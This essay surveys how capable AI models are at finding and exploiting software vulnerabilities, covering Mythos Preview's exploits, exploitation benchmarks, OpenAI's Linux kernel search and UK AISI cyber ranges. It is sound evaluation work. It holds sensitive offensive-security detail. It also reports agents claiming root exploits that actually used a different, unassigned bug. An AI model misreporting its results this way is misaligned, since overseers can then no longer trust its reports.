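Anthropic's post on Mythos Preview makes much larger claims about defended systems. Carlini and colleagues write that the exploits in it work on "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled", although their Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox. They describe complete routes from bug to control for FreeBSD, Linux and web browsers, and the model did more of the work in some than in others.

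FreeBSD is an operating system often used on servers. The 17-year-old bug was in the part that shares files over a network. It resembled the one in the image library, because the code copied data from an incoming message into a space too small for it. Anthropic's staff supplied the test environment and an opening instruction to look for vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the server. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody helped it after the opening instruction.

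The FreeBSD exploit is weaker evidence that the model can defeat defences, because few were in place. FreeBSD did not randomise the kernel's address, and the setting used to build the kernel added canaries to some functions but not to the faulty one. "Fully hardened" here meant FreeBSD as it normally ships. Carlini and colleagues say that from the source code alone, they might have assumed a canary protected the faulty function and dismissed the bug. The working exploit showed that no canary did, which is a good argument for letting defenders build exploits too.

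Outsiders have confirmed part of this account. In a security notice, FreeBSD acknowledges the bug and says that it allows remote code execution in the kernel. The notice is unclear about whether an attacker must log in first. It describes an overflow that a client can trigger without logging in, but its impact statement refers to "an authenticated user". Anthropic says that no login is needed. The bug's entry in a public database, GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), links to an exploit from the security firm Calif, and it listed the firm's material by 1 April, six days before Anthropic's post. Carlini and colleagues mention an independent company, presumably Calif, that got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the same bug with human guidance. Anthropic is still the only source for the claim that Mythos Preview worked alone.

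Mythos Preview failed at the equivalent task on Linux. It found several memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans of the code it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. The model did better when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine and wanted full control. The researchers report nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four vulnerabilities. In one, the first bug revealed where the kernel was in memory, the second exposed the contents of an important data structure, and the third let the model write to memory it should not have been able to change.

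The model was also given a list of 100 public Linux bugs. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and produced working exploits for more than half of those, with no help after the first prompt. The two exploits that Anthropic describes in detail require a network-administration permission that ordinary users don't have on most well-secured machines.

The browser chains involved people more directly. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found the bugs it needed and combined them into a first exploit by itself. Anthropic's staff then "worked with" the model to make the exploits more serious. One then let a malicious site read data belonging to another site, such as the visitor's bank. Another added a browser sandbox escape and an operating system exploit, so that merely visiting a page gave the attacker write access to the kernel. Elsewhere, the post lists a browser sandbox escape among the exploits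 the model wrote autonomously, so it is unclear how much the staff contributed.

| Target | What the model did alone | What people supplied | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, over a network | Found the bug and wrote the exploit | Environment and opening instructions | FreeBSD confirms the bug; another firm published an exploit |
| Linux, over a network | Found bugs but exploited none | Environment and opening instructions | None needed for a failure |
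| Linux, from an ordinary account | Found and combined two to four bugs | Environment and opening instructions | Mostly withheld; a few bugs since fixed |
| Web browsers | Found bugs and built a first exploit | Help in extending it to a full chain | None; details withheld |

Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes computed from files, for exploits it could not yet release. If it later releases a file that matches a hash, readers will know that it had the file in April. Readers cannot tell from a hash what a file contains, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files "could be empty". By July 2026 the post still gave only hashes for the two browser chains. The delay is not suspicious, because Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a bug and publishing, but nobody outside the company and the affected developers could check the chains from the post.

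Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences that work mainly by making exploitation tedious will lose much of their value against models that get through tedious work quickly. They expect hard barriers, including random layout of the kernel, to hold up better. The Linux results fit this reasonably well. Random layout did not stop Mythos Preview, but the model had to find an extra bug to get past it, and it never assembled everything it needed for an attack over the network.

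### Public models since then

Publicly available models have come much closer to Mythos Preview on defended software. No public model in ExploitBench's main runs had managed to run its own code. By the summer, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, OpenAI was reporting ExploitBench scores of 73.5% for its GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of 41 bugs, or 44%, so these scores can't be the shares of bugs fully exploited. They are presumably shares of the benchmark's steps, so GPT-5.6 Sol may still trail Mythos Preview on the hardest steps.

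Two security companies give different accounts of what the same generation of models can do. Hacktron reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built an exploit for the process that handles web pages in a recent version of Chrome "with limited nudges", starting from V8's source code and a build with the heap sandbox on. MindFort found that GPT-5.6 quickly finds vulnerabilities and primitives but cannot build complete chains against hardened targets on its own. Both accounts could be right if the model needed the nudges, or if the remaining steps out of the browser are the hard part. Hacktron also reports only one success, so it is unclear how often the model could repeat it.

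### Three ways to measure reliability

Anthropic later wrote that demonstrations like those in its April post help show off a model's capabilities, but that ideally it would have precise benchmarks. A demonstration shows that something is possible, but not how consistently it happens. People use "reliability" to mean both how consistently an agent succeeds and how consistently the exploit it writes works.

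The most generous measure counts a bug if the agent exploits it in any of several runs. For ExploitBench's main results, Lee and Brumley likewise credited a model with every step it achieved in any of three runs, each with a different random seed (a number that sets the starting conditions). A model can therefore get credit for two steps that it never achieved in the same run. This suits their question of how far a model can get at all.

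A stricter measure looks at each run separately. The choice of measure makes a large difference at Mythos Preview's level, a median of two successful seeds in three on the bugs it could exploit. An agent with a two-in-three chance on every run would succeed at least once in three runs

1 − (1/3)^3 ≈ 0.96, or about 96% of the time,

but would succeed in all three only

(2/3)^3 ≈ 0.30, or about 30% of the time.

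GPT-5.6 was less consistent in *CyberBinGym*. The same runs give a success rate of 25% if at least one of three runs must succeed, 11.7% for the average run, and zero if all three must succeed.

The remaining measure is whether a finished exploit works repeatedly, and whether it works on versions other than the one it was built for. ExploitBench tests the first with its three rounds of rearranged memory. An exploit that works two times in three would pass all three rounds about 30% of the time, and an agent can resubmit as often as its turns allow, so an unreliable exploit could eventually pass. A pass is still good evidence that the exploit does not depend on one lucky arrangement of memory.

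ExploitBench uses the same build of V8 in every round. Lee and Brumley say they do not grade whether an exploit works when the version is uncertain or memory is in a different state from the one in the test. They also leave out the work of turning a laboratory exploit into something an attacker could use, such as getting past security software and keeping access afterwards. They warn against reading their scores as success rates for real attacks.

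An attacker working in private can tolerate an unreliable agent. A run of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost about $204 on average, so three attempts at a bug cost roughly $600, and only one has to work. An unreliable exploit is a bigger problem because it can fail during the attack, when the victim may notice. Longer chains fail more often. If each of four parts works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 66% of the time (0.9^4). A failure in the kernel part may also crash the entire machine.

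Practising on a copy of the software helps an attacker only if he knows which version the victim runs. If he doesn't, the agent may be able to adapt the exploit to each likely version, but Wang and colleagues note that a change of kernel version or settings can require an entirely different strategy. None of the three exploitation benchmarks runs a finished exploit unchanged on neighbouring versions, so there is no measured rate of how often one would still work.

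## Searches for vulnerabilities nobody has reported

An agent searching current software has no guarantee that there is a bug to find, as it does in an exploitation test. Even so, by November 2026, AI systems had found hundreds of unreported vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and hundreds more in Firefox, which people had been searching for many years. The strongest models can therefore discover vulnerabilities as well as reproduce them. Actual searches proved this, though they are much harder to grade than benchmarks. A model's score at reproducing known vulnerabilities is still weak evidence that it can discover new ones.

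A search for unreported vulnerabilities has no list of correct answers to check the results against. If an agent reports forty bugs, they could be most of the bugs in the software or a tenth of them, and any of the forty may be wrong or may be a bug that another researcher recently reported.

### Ten flawed functions in ten thousand

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a vulnerability. A model reads every function, flags 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, and they sound like those of a good detector. The model flags

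10 × 0.90 = 9 flawed functions and

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 sound ones.

Only nine of about 509 reports are correct, which is under 2%. If a maintainer needs an hour to dismiss each false report, she would spend about 500 hours on false reports to find the nine real bugs.

Most of the reports are wrong because sound functions outnumber flawed ones by 999 to one. Catching all ten flawed functions would add only one correct report. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would leave about ten false reports, and nearly half of all the reports would then be correct.

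The model can filter out most false alarms itself by trying to build a PoC for each suspected bug and running it with a sanitizer. If it succeeds for six of the nine real bugs and none of the 500 false ones, the maintainer receives six reports, all correct. The filter also discards the three real bugs without a PoC, so it saves her time but misses more real bugs.

This filter works very well for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. The filter fails for flaws that cause no memory error, like the one in the insurance company's claims website. Carlini and colleagues say they have no near-perfect check for such bugs, but they report that Mythos Preview found many, including ways to log in without a password.

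### Big Sleep, planted bugs and CyberGym's new finds

Big Sleep, an agent from Google's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, made one of the earliest public discoveries. In November 2024, Google announced that the agent had found an exploitable memory error in the very widely used database SQLite, and that the developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. Staff had given Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for similar unfixed problems. This method, called variant analysis, gives the agent a better starting point than an open-ended request to find bugs. The bug was still new, though, and 150 hours of processor time spent fuzzing afterwards failed to find it.

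In August 2025, Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities. Big Sleep had found and reproduced each one by itself, and a person had checked each report before it went to the maintainers. These announcements covered only successes, so they don't show how often a search found nothing.

Variant analysis is still popular. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, about the company's programme for repairing open-source software, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found models especially effective at it. The firm's system extracts patterns from old vulnerabilities, searches other projects for them, removes duplicates and probable false alarms, and passes the best candidates to engineers.

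DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs, which made it possible to count how many a search missed. Seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted bugs (86%) and patched 43. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 real bugs that the organisers had not planted.

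The organisers know that the systems missed nine of the planted bugs, but nobody knows how many real bugs the systems missed. The 86% detection rate for planted bugs may not apply to real bugs in well-tested code, which are probably harder to find because earlier fuzzers and reviewers overlooked them. The 18 real bugs the systems found are therefore better evidence of discovery than the 54 planted ones, even though no detection rate can be calculated for them.

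Agents working on CyberGym, the reproduction benchmark, found some unreported vulnerabilities by accident, when files they had written to trigger old bugs also crashed the current versions of the programs. The researchers then had agents deliberately search 431 OSS-Fuzz projects for new vulnerabilities, without giving them any descriptions. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 zero-days, and GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and seven zero-days. The two models had four zero-days in common. Including the accidental finds, the total was 34.

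Fewer than half of GPT-5's crashes became confirmed zero-days, so counting crashes would have more than doubled its apparent success. The overlap between the two models' findings can also be used to estimate roughly how many bugs they both missed, a method biologists use to count fish. GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven bugs, or 57%. If it also found 57% of all the bugs that such agents could find, its 22 bugs imply a total of about 38, which is 13 more than the 25 the two models found between them. The true total is probably higher, because both models tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes GPT-5's share look larger than it is.

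### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to find and fix bugs before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's own searches used a simple scaffold in which the model first rated a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then started from different files so that they would not all find the same bug. Each agent could read the code, run the program and use a debugger. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

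The best comparison with earlier models is a severity test on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of what the program does next.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 (full control) |
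|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many ordinary crashes as the older models, and it was the only model to reach the top tier. It did so on ten fully patched programs, so the bugs had not already been fixed. Ten in 7,000 runs is one in 700, so a single trial on a single program would almost certainly have shown no difference between the models at that tier.

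A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had similar odds. About a thousand runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old bug that let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. The code checked the end of a range of data but not its start, which was usually harmless. But a start value far outside the normal limits made a calculation overflow, and the system then treated one number as both too low and too high. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure means little because nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

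Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, the video library. One result was a 16-year-old bug that appears only when a single video frame is divided into 65,536 pieces, whereas ordinary video uses a few. Anthropic says that automated tools had executed the faulty line five million times without detecting the bug. Executing the line reveals the bug only if the data contains the one unusual value that makes it fail, and a model can work out that value by reading the code. The researchers thought the bug would be hard to exploit.

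Carlini and colleagues' largest claim, that they found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, had been checked much less. By April, outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if this held for the rest, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. But they send the most severe bugs to reviewers first, so the 198 are not a random sample, and agreement may be lower among the others.

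Fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had a complete fix at that point. Most had not yet reached a maintainer, so the low figure is a poor measure of whether the reports were right. Carlini had already run into the same delay with an older model. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, an account of a talk he gave, he had several remotely exploitable Linux bugs, a kind he had never found before. He also had several hundred crashes he had not reported because he had not had time to check them.

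ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) cites a later report, published by Mozilla in May, that the AI model Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, or 64%. These 271 are firmer evidence than the thousands of unreviewed reports, because Mozilla's developers accepted each one as a flaw worth fixing. The count does not show how many of the 271 an attacker could have used.

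### Whether small models find the same bugs

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE argued that Mythos Preview's discoveries were less exclusive than they seemed. It gave small, cheap models the code containing some of the bugs Anthropic had publicised. All eight recognised the FreeBSD bug from the previous section, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time. Another small model worked out the main steps of the OpenBSD bug. AISLE concluded that the advantage lies mostly in the system around the model, which chooses where to look, checks the results and gets them to maintainers. Such a system could split a whole program into pieces and give each one to a cheap model.

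Critics replied that AISLE had done the hard part by choosing the code. Someone who already knows where a bug is can pick out the right function, and a model shown that function is closer to reproducing a bug than to discovering one. A test that contains only flawed functions also can't reveal false alarms. A model that called everything vulnerable would get a perfect score, but it would also report all 10,000 functions in the invented program.

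AISLE has a reasonable answer to part of this, because Anthropic's scaffold also pointed each agent at one file. But Mythos Preview ranked the files itself, without being told where the bugs were, and each agent could then read the rest of the program and test whether suspected bugs were real.

A 2025 experiment suggests that results can depend heavily on which code a model is given. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested OpenAI's o3 on a Linux bug that he had found by hand. When he supplied about 3,300 lines of relevant code, o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs and produced 28 false reports. When he supplied about 12,000 lines, it found the bug in one run of 100, but it also found a different bug that nobody had reported, CVE-2025-37899. Heelan used no tools or scaffold, so o3 had no way to test its findings, and newer models would surely do better. Still, o3 did much worse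 with less than four times as much code, and searching a whole operating system involves millions of lines.

The small models' results show that they can recognise certain serious bugs when someone points to the right place, but they don't test AISLE's wider claim. That would require running a cheap model over all of OpenBSD on the same $20,000 budget and counting the real bugs and the false alarms. The budget would cover many more attempts with a cheap model, which might do better than a large one even with a poor success rate, provided it could also build the PoCs needed to weed out its mistakes. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since AISLE sells a system that finds bugs and Anthropic sells the large models.

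### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest search with published costs took place in mid-October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the latest Linux kernel. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which the company unveiled on 5 November. OpenAI was looking mainly for privilege-escalation bugs, which let someone with an ordinary account gain full control of the machine (root access).

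Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026) gives the cost of each stage in fees for using the model.

| Stage | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing code that ordinary users can reach | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million lines (7% of the kernel) | $3,426 |
| Searching it (12 hours) | 2,308 possible bugs, duplicates removed | $316,549 |
| Reproducing them with a sanitizer (30 hours) | 1,724 bugs | $73,330 |
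| Building exploits | 1,169 root exploits and 291 PoCs that leak protected information | $775,929 |

The total cost was $1,213,430, including about $44,000 for work outside these four stages. Nearly two thirds of the money was spent on exploits. Reproducing the bugs accounted for 6%, or about $32 per candidate, which is very little compared with the cost of a maintainer's time.

Three quarters of the candidates were reproducible, whereas under 2% of the reports in the invented example were correct. OpenAI attributes only 3.1% of the remaining 584 to faulty reasoning by the model. The others failed for reasons such as needing higher privileges or conditions that were hard to recreate in time. Even if all 584 were false alarms, the search would still be very accurate. The agents investigated suspicious code instead of judging each function at a glance, and the opening stage had directed them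 to code that was more likely to contain bugs. Bugs were also common in that code, and the agents reproduced about one for every 1,600 lines they searched.

OpenAI decided whether a bug was exploitable by having agents try to exploit it. After reproduction, 1,238 candidates looked capable of giving root access. The agents attacked each one on a virtual machine running a common Linux distribution with its normal protections on, including random layout of the kernel. A successful exploit had to give an ordinary user root access. This test provides stronger evidence than a severity rating because the attack has to work, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that a bug is harmless. The agents produced 1,169 working exploits, which came from 948 distinct bugs after the researchers grouped those that shared a cause.

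Agents' claims of success also needed checking. In an earlier run, agents reported 200 root exploits, but people found that 20 used an unknown bug instead of the assigned one, as sometimes happened in Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym. Those 20 exploits did gain root, but they provided no evidence about the bugs OpenAI wanted to assess. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the right bug. It says its researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

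Some of the 948 may not have been new when the agents found them. By the end of the ten-day scan and analysis, 61 already had a patch in the main kernel, 43 had one waiting and 299 were under public discussion, according to Help Net Security. Together, these three groups make up 403 of the bugs, or 43%. OpenAI's own reports may have made some of them public, and other people may have found the rest independently. So between 545 and 948 were known only to OpenAI when its agents found them, and even the lower figure is very large by past standards. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the announcement reads like marketing for a new product.

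The average of $1,279 per bug leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its work, but it is still useful for comparing models. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 such bugs in July for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. Over the next three months, the cost per bug fell by nearly 60% and the number found rose more than fivefold.

OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google competition with a hardened kernel that offers attackers fewer ways in. The system produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours, at a cost of $32,936. By then, Google had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this type from all entrants in 2026. If Google accepts the 21 as well, they will show that the system can match months of work by specialists on a target that OpenAI didn't design.

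People outside the large AI companies report similar discoveries on a smaller scale. Bugcrowd says an AI system from the security firm Theori, a finalist in DARPA's challenge, found a Linux bug called Copy Fail in about an hour from a single prompt. The bug gives any logged-in user root access on several major distributions. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes how a researcher used AI to help find a kernel bug, trigger it and improve the exploit for a hacking contest. He says the AI helped him work quickly but had "clear blind spots", and that his own judgement was still crucial.

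All of these Linux bugs require the attacker to have access to the machine already, so none lets a stranger break in over the internet.

### A benchmark with no known answer

CatastropheBench, which the security company ZeroPath released in July 2026, tests whether AI agents can carry out that kind of remote break-in. An agent gets the source code of a current release, but no hints or internet access, and has to run code on a machine that uses that release. The seven targets are Firefox and six programs that run on servers across the internet: OpenSSH, Apache httpd, nginx, Apache Tomcat, PostgreSQL and MySQL. None had a known vulnerability of the required kind when ZeroPath chose it, and the company planted none, according to Valentine (2026) in *Introducing CatastropheBench*, so a break-in may be impossible.

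ZeroPath can still check for success without an answer key. Each target has a small program that records every time it runs, and only this program can read a set of fresh secrets. The agent must make the target run the program and return the secrets. The scorer then repeats the finished attack on a new copy of the target and on a differently built one that the agent has never seen, so an attack that depends on the details of one machine won't get a full score.

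GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored zero. Each had 19 runs, on current releases of the server programs and on releases from 2010 and 2015. Opus 5 refused the task in ten of its runs, so it made only nine attempts.

Valentine cautions that a zero shows only that these agents failed on these releases within the time allowed, not that the programs are secure or that another set-up would fail. The small number of runs makes the zero even weaker evidence. An agent with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would score zero in 19 runs about 68% of the time. Anthropic's search needed around a thousand runs to find OpenBSD's worst bug, so a handful of runs would probably have missed it.

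The agents' failure to break into any of the old software versions also suggests that the test may be too short to detect the skill it is meant to measure. ZeroPath added those versions because it expected them to be easier, and developers have fixed many flaws in these programs since 2015. ZeroPath included two deliberately vulnerable programs to confirm that the scorer registers a successful attack, but easy targets can't show how often an agent would succeed on a hard one.

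A single success would mean much more than the zeros do, because it would prove that the agent had found and exploited an unknown flaw in software that a large part of the internet relies on. Valentine says that ZeroPath would treat a success as a live zero-day, stop broad testing and contact the software's developers before publishing anything. The zeros are only mildly reassuring until somebody runs the benchmark many more times, with models that don't refuse.

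### What reaches the maintainers

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet, complained throughout 2025 about long, confident AI-assisted reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. By his count, about 5% of the reports that year described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. He ended curl's cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send bad ones. But he warmly praised a list of problems that a researcher sent him in September 2025, which led to dozens of fixes. The researcher had used several AI tools, including ZeroPath's, and someone who understood the code had sorted the results before Stenberg received them.

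The Linux developers' main problem in 2026 was correct reports that duplicated one another. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* cites Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, who said in March that reports to the private security list had risen over two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, but many researchers were running the same tools on the same code and finding the same bugs. Because the list was private, they couldn't see what others had already sent. Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

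The project now treats bugs found with AI as public from the start, reasoning that anyone with the same tool can find them. It also requires the sender to include a PoC they have checked. This means the sender does the work of applying the filter from the invented example before the report reaches the maintainers.

Even a real bug may not be worth much attention. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the number of listed vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500, mainly because AI tools were finding old bugs. Many were minor flaws in drivers for obsolete hardware, and some reports still described bugs that didn't exist. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch were low-priority changes prompted by AI. The developers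 have deleted some old drivers because hardly anyone uses them and AI tools kept finding bugs in them.

OpenAI, which sends such reports, holds a similar view, saying that the challenge in its Linux search was "not discovery, but determining which findings could be reproduced" and which mattered most. Its agents now also write patches, and maintainers have begun using AI models to review patches and filter out false reports. According to ITPro, Torvalds wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

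## Simulated attacks on whole networks

Tests on single programs end, at most, with control of one machine, such as the insurance company's photograph server. To study what an attacker could do next, researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a goal somewhere inside them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several, and by December 2026 two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest one in every uninterrupted run. No security team was monitoring that network, so the result doesn't show how the models would do on a monitored network.

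### What a range adds and leaves out

An agent on a range starts without knowing how many machines there are, how they are connected or which one holds its target. It may have to find a password on one machine to get into a second, then use the second to reach a third. Most steps depend on earlier ones, so an agent that completed each of 32 steps 98% of the time would finish about half its runs.

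AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. The security company Irregular gives another reason for using longer scenarios. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks understate the risk. Its observation suggests the opposite, since a model that passes these tests but can't combine the tasks would look more dangerous than it is.

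Ranges are easier than real networks in several ways. AISI's early ones have no defenders or defensive software, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI describes them as chains of vulnerabilities that experts have arranged in order, so a route to the goal is certain to exist, which a real attacker can't assume. AISI has also chosen the target and given the agent access to its network.

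A range without ordinary users can be easier to attack, because no employee will notice a computer behaving oddly, or harder, because there is nobody to trick into granting access.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. It has about 20 machines in four separate sections, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

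In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a higher limit would have raised Mythos Preview's score.

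A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts and that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10 for the older version. With so few attempts, a gap at least as large as the one between the two versions would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if both had the same chance of finishing. The newer version also finished a second range that the older one had failed to finish, which makes a real improvement more likely.

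Both models did much better on AISI's self-contained tasks than on the range. AISI estimates that six of those tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time with only 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit, but it failed seven of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. This may be partly because the range is longer than any of the tasks, the longest of which takes about 12 hours.

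In a July 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (which anybody can download and run), matched Opus 4.6 on 70 self-contained tasks but did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. This difference is harder to explain by the attack's length alone. Two models with equal scores on separate tasks can therefore differ in how well they carry out a long attack. The Decoder notes that AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. AISI also can't tell whether a model fails on a range because it lacks security skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

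AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model, once given access, could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without help. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could do the same to well-defended networks.

### Average steps and finished attacks

In AISI's results for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was moderately ahead of Opus 4.6 in average steps completed, at 22 to 16. Its lead looks larger when counting finished attacks, since it completed three and Opus 4.6 completed none.

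The averages also don't show how much the runs varied. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three finished attempts account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. So when Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did. Most of its lead in average steps came from the three finished runs.

The average number of steps completed is useful for comparing models that never finish an attack, since they all score zero when only finished attacks count. But it counts every step equally, although one may take a minute and another may require a method the model never finds. A model can complete many easy steps and stop at the first hard one. It is also hard to estimate damage from the average. An attacker who wants customer records may find them halfway through the network, while one who wants to shut the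 company down may gain nothing from completing 31 of 32 steps.

How often a model finishes the attack is the better measure when it works alone, but the share of the work it can do is more informative when a skilled person can help it past a difficult step.

Neither measure shows what a model could have done after the step that stopped it. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs equipment such as pumps and valves in a plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so, as AISI pointed out, its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions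 by any model.

### Zero Energy, a network with protections on

By the summer, The Last Ones was becoming too easy to show which of the best models was stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, just ahead of Mythos 5, and on average both nearly completed it. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

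Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection, software that tries to detect and stop malicious activity. The agents' goal was to obtain the secret that protects the main administrator account in the research section. They had no login details and no other instructions. AISI planted no route to the goal, so the range might have had no solution.

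Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours. AISI saw both models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

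| Range | Model | Finished attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automatic protection, nobody responding |
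| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automatic protection, nobody responding |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automatic protection, nobody responding |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the result was not luck, since a model with less than about a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all twelve under 5% of the time. Sol's failure is just as informative, because Sol had been the best model on The Last Ones. Its near-perfect performance on that weakly defended network, which had a route planted in it, did not carry over to a hardened network without one.

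A misconfigured router gave the Astra models an easier start than AISI intended by letting them reach protected internal machines without first taking over the outward-facing servers. The runs therefore show what the models can do from inside a network, but very little about whether they could break into one. AISI plans to fix the error and test both starting positions. It had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards login credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most companies use.

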